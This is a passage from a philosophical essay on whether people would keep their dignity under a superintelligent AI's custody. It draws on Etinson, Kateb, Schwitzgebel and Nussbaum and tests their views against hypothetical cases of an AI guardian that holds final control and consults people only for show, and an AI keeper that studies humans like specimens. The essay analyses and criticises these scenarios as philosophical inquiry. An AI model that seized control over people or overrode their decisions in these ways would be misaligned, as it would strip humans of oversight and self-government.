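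Above all, in every one of these cases a court had authority over the jailer, and people in superintelligent custody have no such court. Prison law therefore shows that equal rank can survive almost total dependence on a keeper if other institutions uphold it, but not that it would survive if the keeper controlled those institutions too.

### Whether noble rank is the right model

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks we should give up the idea of dignity altogether. He argues this partly by attacking the "aristocratic" conception, which treats dignity as a high social rank. Etinson (2019) defends that conception against him in *On ‘aristocratic’ dignity*.

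Sangiovanni first objects that the account of dignity as rank misidentifies what is wrong with slavery and torture. If these practices violated dignity by making it hard to maintain a dignified bearing, the victim's posture would seem to matter more than the cruelty. Etinson replies that dignity need not explain everything wrong with torture, and that Sangiovanni's idea of rank is too narrow. A president's rank requires dignified conduct from the president, but also courtesy from other people and suitable surroundings, such as the White House. Human rank likewise calls for respectful treatment and decent living conditions. Slavery denies people both and puts one person wholly under another's power.

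Sangiovanni argues that if people can lose their dignity, some people have none. A hero who keeps his composure under torture would also have no complaint, because the torturer never took his dignity. Etinson adds the puzzle that torture might make itself permissible by destroying the dignity that prohibits it. He answers with Gilabert's distinction between status-dignity and condition-dignity. Torturers can take away the dignified condition that a person's status calls for, but not the status itself, so both the hero and the broken victim can appeal to it. The distinction also answers Sangiovanni's third objection, that people who bear themselves better would have a stronger claim to respect, because bearing affects people's condition and not their status. Etinson regards human dignity as a lower limit that remains when people lose their other ranks, as when a judge loses her office or a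 criminal his good name.

Sangiovanni would rather base moral equality on our vulnerability to social cruelty, which includes treating people as animals, instruments or objects. He also counts treating adults as children, so he could condemn the guardian without mentioning dignity. Etinson thinks this changes little, because all these forms of cruelty attack people's standing, which is what dignity has traditionally meant.

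He seems right about that, and his replies work well against human tyrants, but less well against an AI that could abolish ranks, because they assume that status-dignity survives any change in people's condition. Etinson admits that he isn't sure what gives people this status. If human institutions give it, the AI could end the status by ending the institutions. If something else does, we can use the theory of rank to explain what people in custody are owed, but not why they are still owed it.

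## Whether a superior machine can outrank or humiliate human beings

If human institutions don't give people their high rank, their place in nature might. Toscano (2011), in *Human Dignity As High Moral Status*, explains that dignity traditionally meant a high position in nature as well as in society. Human beings have long claimed such a position above the other animals, and a superintelligence might end it just by existing. It might also lower people by the way it treated them, as tyrants humiliate their subjects. These dangers are separate, because a superior machine might do people no harm, and a machine superior only in power might treat them with contempt.

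### The greatest type of being, so far

George Kateb distinguishes the equal status of individuals from the stature of the species, and he includes humanity's place in nature in his definition of dignity. The core idea of human dignity, he writes in a sentence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is "that on earth, humanity is the greatest type of being". Elsewhere in his book he calls humans the highest species on Earth "so far".

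In *Human Dignity*, an essay about his book of the same name, Kateb (2011) argues without appealing to religion that humanity is the highest species. He thinks being the only species that is partly non-natural is enough to give humanity this rank. Language lets people build a second world alongside the natural one, and it makes them free, creative and unpredictable. Being partly non-natural also equips us for what he calls the stewardship of nature, which no other species can perform. This means preserving what we can of nature on Earth, trying to learn the truth about the universe, and admiring it.

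Kateb argues for human stewardship on the assumption that ours is, for now, the only mind in the universe, or the only one we can reach. A superintelligence with a mind of its own would probably make that assumption false. It would use language at least as well as we do, and because people made it, it would arguably be less a part of nature than we are. It might also understand the universe better and look after the Earth more carefully. Kateb could object that a machine isn't a species, so it can't be a higher one. But his core idea concerns types of being, and in writing "so far" he seems to have thought that something might overtake us.

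On Kateb's theory, people would then lose their stature but not their status. Status concerns how individuals stand towards one another, and each person would still be unique and no other person's inferior. The loss of stature would not depend on custody. Even if a company kept such a machine in a laboratory under complete human control, humanity would no longer be the greatest type of being on Earth. If the company then launched the machine into space, humanity would regain its stature, although nobody on Earth had changed. Dignity seems too important to depend on where the machine is.

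Kateb's idea of stewardship suggests a criticism of the keeper in the reserve case. Remy Debes, in a 2011 review of Kateb's book, explains that a steward should treat nature as if it deserved to know that someone was serving it, and speak to it "as if it became a you". Kateb knows that nature can't hear. The keeper looks after people much as a steward looks after nature, but never speaks to them, even though they could answer.

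### Whether dignity requires being the best

Debes thinks Kateb asks too much of a theory of dignity, which should explain what is distinctive about being human but need not show that humans are superior. In an earlier article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Debes distinguishes "a distinctive value belonging to humans" from "a value that belongs distinctively to humans". The first differs from other values, for instance because nobody has to earn it, while the second is a value that only humans have. Debes thinks dignity needs to be distinctive only in the first way. If rationality turned out to be the best basis for dignity, he writes, we wouldn't want to give up that basis on discovering that chimps and whales were rational or that Martians had been trying to contact us for millennia.

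A rational AI would be in the same position as Debes's Martians. If people have dignity because they can reason, another reasoner would also have dignity without reducing theirs. The Martians share our rationality, whereas a superintelligence would surpass it. Debes's reply still holds if dignity depends on being able to reason and not on reasoning better than anyone else.

Doomen (2012), another critic of Kateb, points out in *Book review of Human Dignity, George Kateb* that a species can be unique without being elevated. If that is right, ceasing to be unique need not lower us either. Doomen also makes a complaint that applies to Debes. We honour athletes because most people can't do what they do, and an honour that every human being receives automatically seems to him to mean nothing. This is true of medals but not of legal protections, since immunity from arrest for debt is worth having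 even when everyone has it. Whether a superior machine threatens dignity therefore depends on whether dignity is more like a medal or a legal immunity.

In *Human Indignity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) argues that if AIs become more intelligent than people, the indignity will come from "being relegated to an inferior place in the world" and from losing to machines at work and in everything else people care about. He also predicts that AIs will grant themselves special rights, reduce ours and justify this by our relative "feeblemindedness". He seems to treat both as indignities, but being outperformed is different from having one's rights reduced. Chess computers have been able to beat the world champion since the 1990s, and it would be odd to say that grandmasters have had less human dignity since. It would be an indignity, though, if a machine barred them from voting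 because they were worse at chess than it was.

### Moral status above that of persons

Even if people keep their dignity, a superintelligence might matter more than they do. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, and it has a higher status if they count for more or if others may do less to it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, notes that most of his colleagues put human beings at the top. When they say that humans have "full" moral status, they imply that nothing could have more. One could argue against them as follows:

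1. Human beings have a higher moral status than dogs because they have greater mental capacities.
2. A superintelligence might exceed human beings in those capacities by as much as they exceed dogs.
3. So a superintelligence might have a higher moral status than human beings.

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who writes about human enhancement, denies that the conclusion follows. He thinks personhood is a threshold. All beings who can be accountable for reasons, meaning they can respond when asked to justify what they do, have the same high status. Further ability adds nothing to it, just as a perfect score on a driving test earns the same licence as a bare pass. A being much wiser and kinder than we are would deserve more admiration, which is a form of appraisal respect and varies with merit, but it would not have a stronger claim to recognition respect.

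Our treatment of one another fits Buchanan's view. Schwitzgebel observes that we don't give people more moral consideration for feeling joy and suffering more intensely, or for being more rational, productive or creative. He thinks it plausible that a certain level of these capacities is enough for full moral consideration, and that a superhuman being above that level would be our moral equal.

But we have only applied this rule to one another, and the differences between human beings may be too small to matter. Schwitzgebel suggests that a being might have so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from us in kind. Jeff McMahan has worried that such beings would make ordinary people easier to sacrifice. Most of us think it is acceptable to kill an animal for purposes that would never justify killing a person. If our greater capacities explain this, a being with far greater capacities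 might be entitled to treat us similarly. Douglas (2013) argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* that Buchanan has not answered this sort of worry. It also seems suspiciously convenient that moral status should rise from frogs to dogs to people and then stop with us.

Buchanan's best defence is probably that accountability differs in kind from anything dogs have. Once someone can ask for a justification and assess it, others owe them one, and it is hard to think of a further step that would change things as much. Schwitzgebel replies that we might be unable to think of it. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be some capacity, which he calls Z, that is equally far beyond us and gives its possessors a higher status. Anyone who believes that only pleasure matters, or only practical reason, can reject this, but someone who thinks that several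 things give a being moral status has no obvious reason to think humans have all of them.

Nobody can rule out Z, but people in custody would have no good reason to take the AI's word that it has Z. An AI that wanted them to submit could claim to have it either way, and human rulers have often claimed superiority they didn't have. But if the AI really had Z, people's doubts wouldn't lower its status, even if those doubts were justified.

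Schwitzgebel also asks how to count an AI that could split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It might deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred, or some number in between. Yampolskiy argues that because software can copy itself almost without limit, AIs with the right to vote would soon make human votes irrelevant. A guardian could therefore give every human and every AI one vote and never lose an election. Humans would have hardly any influence, even though no copy outranked them.

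### What a higher status would permit

If McMahan's worry is right and the AI does have a higher status, people still wouldn't have lost anything they had in themselves. Dogs presumably mattered as much after human beings evolved as before. But the AI's higher status might permit it to treat people in ways that would violate their dignity if another human being did the same, just as we may keep animals on a reserve for study but may not keep people there. People who say that nothing can destroy human dignity tend to overlook the possibility that it could survive and yet forbid the AI very little.

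*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes an argument of this type about politics. People usually think we have the right to set up democratic institutions that exclude children by law and that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might therefore have the right to replace our institutions with better ones in which we couldn't usefully take part.

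The guardian could use this argument, but it wouldn't be enough to justify final control over people's own affairs. We exclude children only until they grow up into citizens. A right to run complicated institutions also wouldn't entitle the guardian to abolish simpler ones. It could manage its own affairs by methods that no human being understood and still leave people in charge of theirs, as in Bales's example of a flourishing human society on an Earth surrounded by an AI civilisation. To justify final control, it would have to show that people couldn't manage their own affairs, or that letting them do so would endanger others.

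The existence of higher beings might also leave our moral standing unchanged. Nick Bostrom argued in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that human dignity is compatible with the dignity of posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond ours. He was answering opponents of human enhancement such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama. Bostrom pointed out that Western societies once reserved full moral standing for a small group of men and have since extended it to many others. He thought they could extend it again, to enhanced people and to minds made of silicon.

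His precedents support the claim that dignity isn't scarce, since men did not lose theirs when women gained recognition. They are less reassuring about custody, because in each of them the people who already had power admitted others to a society they controlled. Under superintelligent custody, the AI would have the power, and human beings would be hoping for admission.

### A ruler that matters less than its subjects

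All these comparisons assume that the AI has some moral status. In an earlier paper, *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) assumes that an AI with no conscious experiences would fall far short of being a person, by which he means a being that deserves the same moral consideration as we do. On this assumption, an unconscious superintelligence couldn't outrank anyone, however intelligent it was, because it would matter less for its own sake than any human being.

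An unconscious AI would have no interests that counted, so it could not justify restricting people by appealing to its own interests, though it could still appeal to theirs. An unconscious guardian could argue, perhaps correctly, that people lived longer under its rule. The keeper in the reserve case would have a harder task, since its research would have to benefit people or other conscious beings. On Kateb's theory, an unconscious AI might also leave humanity's stature intact, because it could record everything about the universe but couldn't wonder at it.

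People in custody might never find out whether their ruler was conscious. Schwitzgebel calls an AI's personhood debatable if it is reasonable to think that the AI is a person and also reasonable to think that it falls far short of being one. He is mainly concerned with AIs whose treatment is up to us. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for things with no interests worth the sacrifice, and if we don't, we may commit terrible wrongs against persons. People in custody couldn't grant or refuse the AI anything, but they would still have to decide whether they owed it any consideration, for example if they found a way to switch it off.

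### Ordinary wrongs and degrading ones

An AI can treat people badly whatever its moral status, but not all bad treatment attacks a person's dignity. Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, tries to find out what sets attacks on dignity apart by comparing two versions of each of three crimes.

- Bicycle theft: Sheila locks her bicycle outside her workplace and someone steals it. In the second version, she is disabled, the bicycle is an expensive custom-built model that she needs to get around independently, and the thief wants to deprive her of it.
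- Vandalism: teenagers throw a rock through the window of an empty shop. In the second version, they are young members of the Ku Klux Klan who want to intimidate the owners, an African American family that has just moved into a mostly white neighbourhood.
- Homicide: two armed men try to take Charlie's backpack, and one of them shoots him in the struggle. In the second version, they make him kneel and shoot him from behind, like executioners.

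Etinson thinks the first version of each crime clearly wrongs someone but doesn't clearly violate anyone's human dignity, whereas the second version does. Many theories of dignity can't explain the difference. If we violated people's dignity whenever we violated their rights, an ordinary bicycle theft would obviously violate the owner's dignity. The theft is minor but still obviously wrong, so its being minor can't explain why a violation of dignity isn't obvious too. Theories based on autonomy do better with Sheila, who loses much of her independence in the second version. But they can't explain the difference between the two homicides, since Charlie dies in both.

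Etinson's explanation is that the second versions degrade their victims. He thinks human dignity concerns our basic standing as equals in society, and requires us not to subject people to gross humiliation and to help protect them from it. A team that loses badly is humiliated as a team, and an academic may be humiliated when somebody refutes her life's work, but these are affronts to humbler kinds of dignity, not to human dignity.

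Etinson admits that his reading of the cases isn't the only plausible one. If he is right, though, an AI could wrong every human being without violating anyone's dignity. Suppose that it seized control of the world because it needed the electricity, and took no more interest in the people it displaced than the bicycle thief took in Sheila. It would have stolen their freedom. To show that it had also degraded them, we would have to consider the three forms of degradation that Etinson distinguishes, by looking at what it thought of them, what its conduct expressed and what condition it left them in.

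### Contempt behind good manners

The first form is disrespectful attitudes, which include the belief that someone has less moral value or authority than others, and contempt for a person's qualities. Etinson thinks such attitudes can degrade people even if nobody acts on them. A white supremacist may treat his Black neighbour as an equal while believing the neighbour is inferior, and that belief still degrades the neighbour. Our social position partly consists in how others regard us, just as two people are friends only if each regards the other as a friend.

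The guardian treats people courteously, so whether it degrades them depends largely on what it thinks of them. If it considers them poor at economics and forecasting, that is like a colleague's low opinion of one's work, which may hurt but doesn't attack one's human dignity. It would be much closer to the supremacist if it believed that their claims counted for less than its own. On Buchanan's view that belief would be false, and the guardian would be making the supremacist's mistake. But if the guardian really had a higher moral status, the belief would be true. We can't tell from Etinson's examples whether such a belief could be degrading if true, because in all of them the belief in someone's inferiority is false.

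The keeper in the reserve case might have no opinion of people's standing. Etinson mentions a driver who cuts in during rush hour. The driver behaves badly but doesn't attack anyone's dignity, because he would have done the same to anybody and just wants to get home. The keeper doesn't have quite the same excuse, because it has picked out human beings to study and watches them closely, so it must have some attitude towards them. If it regards them purely as specimens, it shows the disregard that Etinson describes as treating someone as a mere object.

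Etinson defines an attitude as a set of dispositions to perceive, feel, deliberate and act in certain ways towards someone, a definition he borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes. An unconscious AI would have no feelings, but it could be disposed to deliberate and act as though people didn't matter. It is unclear whether that amounts to contempt or only to something that works like it.

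### What courtesy and silence express

The second form is expressing disrespect. What an act expresses depends partly on the reasons for it. In an example Etinson takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man who calls a sick relative because he is worried about her expresses concern. If he hates her and hopes to enjoy how weak she sounds, the same call expresses something quite different.

The guardian's consultations are ambiguous in the same way. It shows people some respect if it asks what they want because their answers might change its plans, but it is managing them if it asks only to keep them calm. Etinson argues that granting people human rights, such as the rights to vote, strike and hold the state to account, expresses confidence in their capacity to make decisions, and that granting these powers to everyone equally expresses equal respect. By withholding final control from everyone,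 the guardian sends the message that none of them can be trusted with their own affairs, however kindly it explains its decision.

In Etinson's view, an agent can express disrespect without intending to, so the guardian could not defend itself just by saying it meant no insult. A government that fails to make public buildings accessible to disabled people shows disregard for them even if it forgot. A man who tells a female colleague a sexist joke insults her even if he doesn't realise it, because social conventions give the joke its meaning.

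Conventions also matter in the reserve case. Among human beings, refusing to answer someone is usually a snub. A newcomer who didn't know this would have an excuse, as would a visitor who didn't burp after dinner where people expect it. The keeper has studied human beings for years, so it presumably knows how they understand silence. If it could answer them and chooses not to, its silence is hard to see as anything but disregard. If it has nothing to say that they could understand, like the humans who look after Conitzer's ants, it could at least tell them that it had heard.

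### Whether dependence is degrading in itself

Losing the marks of social respectability also degrades people. Societies expect their members to meet standards of dress, conduct and living conditions, and look down on those who don't. Etinson lists joblessness, powerlessness and dependence among the conditions that people fear for this reason. The guardian's wards would be powerless and dependent by definition, and if machines did all the work, most might also be jobless. In the reserve case, the keeper might also watch people constantly. In most societies decency requires people to cover their bodies, and those under study might be unable to wash or undress unseen.

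This form of degradation might fade in the guardian case. People look down on dependence partly because others are independent, and in custody nobody would be. Etinson also thinks we should challenge norms that shame people for conditions they can't control, so he could hardly object if the wards stopped being ashamed. But he adds that even if nobody looked down on the poor, indifference to their plight would be an indignity. Similarly, the guardian's refusal to trust people could still be insulting after they stopped finding dependence shameful.

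A harder question is whether their complaint would be about dignity or only pride. Etinson imagines a misogynistic society in which men feel humiliated when asked to cook or clean. He denies that this violates their human dignity, because they object to being brought down to the level of women, and their equality isn't under threat. The women have the real complaint, because custom confines them to work everyone regards as inferior.

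People who resented a superintelligence merely for surpassing them would resemble the men, because they would have lost a privileged position they were used to. Kateb's stature may be such a position. If the AI assigned them a permanently subordinate place because of what they were, they would be more like the women. People in custody might well have both complaints and find it hard to tell them apart. A useful test is whether they would still object if the ruler were human. Those in the guardian case probably would, which suggests that their complaint isn't just wounded pride.

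### Whether only humans can humiliate

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Rainer Forst hold that only human beings can humiliate anyone. If they are right, nothing the AI itself did could humiliate people. The claim is plausible about nature, since a storm that leaves a family homeless doesn't humiliate them, though their neighbours might afterwards.

Etinson sees no reason to agree, and mentions that many people regard the memory loss of dementia as a terrible humiliation. This example isn't decisive, because Margalit and Forst could reply that memory loss is humiliating only because of how people react to it, so human beings are still responsible. Debes's Martians make a better counterexample. Suppose they learned our language and customs and then made their prisoners kneel before shooting them, as in the second version of Charlie's murder. It would be strange to deny that they had humiliated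 anyone just because they weren't human. Humiliation seems to depend on whether the one inflicting it can understand a person's standing and reject it, which an AI might be able to do.

Daniel Statman, another philosopher, stresses intention. In what he calls the pure cases of humiliation, someone acts to degrade a person or to exclude him from a group, perhaps from the human family. The weaker the intention, he thinks, the less justified the victim is in feeling humiliated, and without any such intention the feeling is often unjustified. On this view neither keeper need humiliate anyone, since the guardian wants people to be comfortable and the keeper in the reserve case wants to learn about them.

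Etinson agrees that deliberate humiliation is usually worse than the same act done without that intention. An open insult does particular damage because it stops both sides from even pretending to be equals. But he denies that humiliation requires intention, and torture seems to prove him right. A torturer who wants only information, and bears his prisoner no ill will, still degrades him. Etinson explains this partly by how helpless and exposed torture makes its victims. Custody might likewise degrade people through the condition it put them in, even if the AI wished them well.

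Statman's view is more convincing if the AI has no understanding of people's standing. In that case the AI is like the storm, and anyone who feels snubbed by it has misread it. The people who built it may still have degraded others. If a few engineers knowingly handed everyone else over to a machine that would never answer them, the rest of humanity could reasonably conclude that the engineers held them in contempt. Even Margalit and Forst could accept that complaint.

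### Degradation that nobody feels

The guardian's wards might never discover that their consultations were a sham. In a decision reported in 2005, an English judge held that treatment can be degrading under the European Convention on Human Rights even if the victim is unaware of it. It is enough if right-thinking bystanders would regard the treatment as humiliating the victim and showing a lack of respect for his human dignity. Leslie Burke, who had a degenerative illness, had brought the case against the General Medical Council because he feared that doctors would one day stop giving him food and water by tube. The Court of Appeal later overturned the decision and warned against using the judgment selectively, so the judge's reasoning has more value as an argument than as law.

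The judge's test works well for the guardian's sham consultations. A bystander who knew that the decision had already been made would see that the guardian was humouring people, even if they went home pleased. We can also apply the test to the altered-minds case, where the victims are contented and might not understand an insult if someone explained it to them. The judge asked how right-thinking people would view the treatment, and such people need not be present, so we can apply the test ourselves even if the AI has altered everybody in the case. Most of us would think it degrading to remove a person's wish for a life of her own, however cheerful she was afterwards.

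Etinson sides with the judge. Statman defends the view that humiliation is whatever people experience as humiliating, which implies that the altered people have suffered none. Margalit thinks people are humiliated if they have a sound reason to feel so. Etinson finds this unfair to Sheila, because it seems to imply that she ought to feel ashamed, when only her attackers have anything to be ashamed of. He would rather say that victims are entitled to feel humiliated but need not. On this account, the guardian's wards could know exactly what it thought of them and feel no shame, and the guardian would still have degraded them.

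Like feelings, consent may not settle whether treatment is degrading. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-tossing over the strong objections of Manuel Wackenheim, who had dwarfism and was willingly tossed for pay. The judges held that using a disabled man as a projectile undermined human dignity. Etinson thinks they were concerned with what the spectacle expressed. By the same reasoning, custody could be degrading even if people had voted for it and enjoyed it. But Wackenheim could fairly complain that the court had overruled him about his own dignity. The guardian could also cite this precedent whenever it wanted to overrule its wards for the sake of their dignity.

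## Dignity as a life in which human capabilities can be used

Whether the guardian humiliates people depends largely on what it thinks of them and what its behaviour expresses. Another way to judge custody is by what it leaves people able to do. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pioneered this capability approach to justice. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. Dignity is central to Nussbaum's version of the approach but has no important role in Sen's.

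### Having dignity and living a life worthy of it

Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, holds that human beings have inalienable worth because of their capacities for activity and striving. Basic capabilities are untrained capacities, such as a baby's capacity to learn a language. Internal capabilities are trained ones, such as an adult's ability to speak and argue. A combined capability is a trained capacity plus circumstances that allow the person to use it. An educated woman under a regime that forbids free speech has the internal capability to speak her mind but lacks the combined one.

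Nussbaum bases dignity on basic capabilities for major human activities, and she leaves the list of these capabilities open-ended. She attributes full and equal dignity to any child of human parents who has at least one of them. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, quote her later remark, from *Creating Capabilities* (2011), that dignity is closely related to "active striving". To live a life worthy of that dignity, a person must also have opportunities to develop and use the major capacities. Not every capacity counts; for example, nobody owes people help in developing their capacity for cruelty.

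An innocent man is worth as much in prison as outside, but prison seriously harms him because he can't use his capacities there. Nussbaum writes that rape violates a woman's dignity by using her as a tool and by interfering with her bodily, mental and emotional life, but does not remove or even damage that dignity. Both images come from Roger Williams, a seventeenth-century defender of religious freedom, who called the conscience a jewel. He thought a state could imprison or rape it but could not take away its worth.

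On this account, the AI in the guardian and reserve cases violates people's dignity without destroying it, because it leaves their basic capabilities alone but takes away opportunities to use them. Only the AI in the altered-minds case interferes with basic capabilities, and even then people would keep their dignity as long as they had at least one of the major ones.

The account also explains what is wrong with the lives of later generations under the guardian. People who once governed themselves would keep their political skills and lack only the circumstances for using them. Their grandchildren might never learn those skills, in which case the AI would have deprived them of an internal capability as well as a combined one. Nussbaum can say that the grandchildren are worse off than their grandparents, whether or not they mind, and that their dignity is just as great. If an injury to dignity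 had to frustrate the victim's own standards, contented grandchildren would not have suffered one.

Gilabert draws a similar distinction between status-dignity and condition-dignity. *Inclusive Dignity* uses it to answer the psychologist Steven Pinker, who finds it incoherent to say both that slaves lack dignity and that, because people have dignity, nobody may enslave them. Both statements are true because slaves have status-dignity but lack condition-dignity.

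Nussbaum gives government, by which she means the basic structure of society, the task of providing the conditions that dignity calls for. According to *Inclusive Dignity*, the duty instead falls on every agent that can affect people's interest in keeping, developing and using the capacities that give them dignity. Each such agent owes people support, provided that the support is feasible and the demand reasonable. If an AI that controlled the world could have duties at all, it would therefore owe people this support whether or not it counted as their government, and it could hardly claim that the support was infeasible.

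### The list of ten

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and argues that all are necessary for a life worthy of human dignity. A just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in each, but it need not make anyone use them. A member of the Old Order Amish won't vote, for instance, but can accept that every citizen should have the right to. Affiliation and control over one's environment each have two parts, which appear separately below. The results for custody are mixed, and several depend on what the AI chooses to do.

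| Capability | Guardian case | Reserve case |
|---|---|---|
| Life of normal length | Met: the AI protects people and treats their illnesses | Uncertain: the AI needs a population, but no particular person |
| Bodily health, including food and shelter | Met, if people can refuse treatment | Partly met: the AI feeds people but never asks what care they want |
| Bodily integrity, including free movement and reproductive choice | Met, if people decide for themselves whether to have children | Not met: people can't leave, and the AI may examine them without consent |
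| Senses, imagination and thought, including education and free expression | Met, if people may publish criticism of the AI | Partly met: people can teach and sing, but have no guarantee that this will last |
| Emotions, without crippling fear | Met: people can love and grieve, and have little to fear | Doubtful: people can love, but never know what the AI will do next |
| Practical reason, including planning one's life | Met in private life; doubtful where the AI may overrule people's plans | Doubtful: people can't plan around purposes that the AI never reveals |
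| Affiliation: living with others and caring about them | Met: people have families, friends and clubs | Met, unless the AI separates them |
| Affiliation: self-respect and treatment as an equal | Disputed: people are one another's equals, but the AI trusts none of them with final control | Not met: the AI treats people as specimens |
| Living with animals, plants and nature | Met: people can travel and keep animals | Depends on what else lives in the reserve |
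| Play | Met: people have plenty of leisure | Met: people can still joke and play games |
| Political control over one's environment | Not met: the AI makes all the important decisions | Not met: the AI doesn't even reply |
| Material control, including property and work | Partly met: people can own things and work, but only while the AI allows it | Not met: the AI can search or take anything |

The keeper in the reserve case could not excuse itself by pointing out that people keep animals in much the same way. Nussbaum thinks most animals have their own dignity because they too have capacities they strive to use. On her view, respecting that dignity means not impeding their chances of a flourishing life. The comparison would therefore be more a criticism of how we treat animals than a defence of the keeper.

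The guardian's good results count for less than they seem to, because Nussbaum thinks practical reason should pervade all the other capabilities. Feeding people without giving them a choice does not respect their dignity, and if someone else keeps them healthy without giving them any say, their health is "incompletely human". Nussbaum would let adults climb mountains and take recreational drugs, as long as the state told them about the dangers. A guardian that forbade everything dangerous would therefore fail on health, even if its wards all lived to a hundred.

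### Whether consultation is political control

Political control, as Nussbaum defines it, includes being able to participate effectively in the choices that govern one's life, and having a right to do so. The guardian's consultations might give people effective participation. If a king nearly always follows an adviser's advice, the adviser participates effectively in the king's decisions, even though the king could ignore him. If the guardian often changed its plans because of what people told it, they might have more influence than a single voter has in a large country.

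But they would have no right to that influence, because the guardian could stop asking whenever it liked. Many parliaments could also repeal the right to vote, but voters can usually remove politicians who threaten to do this, whereas the wards cannot remove the guardian.

Nussbaum's account of legal guardianship suggests how far consultation can go. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't vote unaided, and she thinks a legal guardian should help them, if possible as a facilitator rather than a substitute. The guardian of a young woman with such a disability would consult her, learn her preferences as well as possible, and vote for her accordingly, so the vote would still be hers. The AI does the opposite when it consults people and then makes the decision itself. Formosa and Mackenzie add that a guardian can't do everything on someone else's behalf. If someone else plays for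 a child who can't play, the child still hasn't played, and they think the same is true of practical reason.

A more liberal guardian might do better if it let people decide about schools, taxes and parks by binding referendum and kept a veto over a few subjects, such as research into rival AIs. People would take an effective part in many decisions, although the AI could still overrule them on anything by extending its veto. Whether that was enough would depend on where the threshold lies. According to Formosa and Mackenzie, Nussbaum keeps her list vague so that different nations and legislatures can specify it, and she leaves paternalistic measures such as seat-belt laws to democratic politics. In custody, the AI would have the last word on these questions, so it would decide for itself whether it had met the standard.

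### Whether one failure is enough

If all ten capabilities are necessary for a life worthy of human dignity, the guardian's wards don't have such a life when they fall short on even one, however well they do on everything else.

This is a demanding standard. Florence Nightingale's life would have fallen short too, because she died in 1910, before any British woman could vote for a member of Parliament. That is a criticism of the conditions she lived in, even if it sounds insulting, and the suffragettes would have agreed with it.

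The standard is less useful for comparing bad conditions. People in the reserve fall short in far more ways than the guardian's wards do, yet neither group has a life worthy of human dignity. Claassen and Düwell (2012), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory*, also point out that Nussbaum doesn't rank the capabilities, so her theory gives no basis for judging whether a hungry population that governs itself is better or worse off than a well-fed one that doesn't.

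### A Kantian revision

Formosa and Mackenzie think Nussbaum uses "dignity" in two senses without distinguishing them. Status dignity belongs to a person and doesn't come in degrees, much like Gilabert's status-dignity. Achievement dignity belongs to what people do or the state they are in, so people can have more or less of it and can lose it. In Nussbaum's theory, people have achievement dignity if they have all the central capabilities up to the threshold. In Kant's, they have it to the extent that they actually do their duty.

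The two versions lead to different conclusions about custody. A woman in the reserve who does her duty has dignity in Kant's achievement sense, but she lacks it in Nussbaum's sense through no fault of her own, and this gives her a claim of justice.

Formosa and Mackenzie also defend Kant against the charge that he denies dignity to people who can't reason well. They take him to base dignity on a capacity for morality that someone could develop with training and help, much like Lee's radical capacity. Nussbaum calls this a basic capability, and young children have it. Formosa and Mackenzie would give nearly everyone with a severe cognitive disability the benefit of the doubt, since nobody knows what they might achieve with much better support. By the same reasoning, people whose moral education the guardian had neglected for generations would still have their status dignity.

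Formosa and Mackenzie propose that Nussbaum should sometimes require people to use a capability. Someone who is fasting can have the capability to eat well without using it. But it makes little sense to say that a man with no self-respect has the capability for it, and they think practical reason is similar. They therefore suggest that a just society should insist on adequate levels of self-respect and of the education people need to reason well.

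This standard would be harder for the guardian to meet. Leaving people free to think about how to live wouldn't be enough if, after years of excellent advice, nobody did. But the standard would also give the guardian more reasons to interfere. Nussbaum sees no reason for the state to stop people from choosing a humiliating friendship or marriage if no crime is involved. A guardian responsible for everyone's self-respect might disagree, and under its custody nobody could stop it from going too far.

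### Freedom to leave or change a way of life

Claassen and Düwell doubt that the concept of dignity adds anything to Nussbaum's theory. She first chose the ten capabilities by asking what makes a life truly human, and the list did not change when she began to write about dignity. They illustrate the problem with a character called the Humorless Warrior, who rarely laughs and prefers fighting to talking. Both traits are recognisably human, so he can ask why the list includes laughter but not fighting. He can also complain that the state taxes him to support a capability he considers worthless.

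Many people care little for politics, so the guardian could also ask why a dignified life requires a share in political control and not merely good government. Nussbaum relies partly on intuition here, and after generations of comfortable custody, people might not share hers.

*An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017), by the political philosopher Rutger Claassen, offers an alternative both to Nussbaum's list of capabilities and to Sen's view that the public should choose them by reasoning together. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Capabilities in a Just Society* explains his central idea, navigational agency. People always live within social practices, but they should be able to move between them, leave them, or have a fair chance of reforming them. For this they need civil liberties and education, a decent level of health, food and housing, and a part in democratic decisions.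 Each person's threshold is whatever he or she needs to develop navigational agency.

On this theory, play and contact with nature matter only so far as agency requires them, so the guardian would get less credit for providing them. Its wards could change their jobs, religions and spouses, but they could not leave or reform custody, which is itself a practice and governs all the others. Citizens of a democracy can't easily leave the system of states either, but they can try to change it. People in the reserve are worse off still, because they have no legal standing and their keeper ignores any reform they suggest.

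Claassen also wants equality in positional goods, whose value depends on how much other people have. Political power is presumably one of these. If so, the guardian would not improve people's position much by giving them better information and more forums for debate while keeping far more power for itself.

He argues that anyone who takes part in social practices must, on reflection, see themselves as able to navigate between them. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews expects this step to attract the most scepticism, but finds the ideal attractive even without it. A contented ward might never think of herself this way. That would be a good reason not to force politics on her, but it would hardly justify denying everyone else the chance to take part.

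### The generous keeper

A critic could object that the capability account implies that a sufficiently generous superintelligent guardian could secure people's dignity. Governments are supposed to provide the ten capabilities, and the guardian could provide most of them better than any government has. Nussbaum describes a district in West Bengal where many mothers die because of anaemia, unsafe water and the distance to medical facilities. The guardian could presumably prevent nearly all these deaths.

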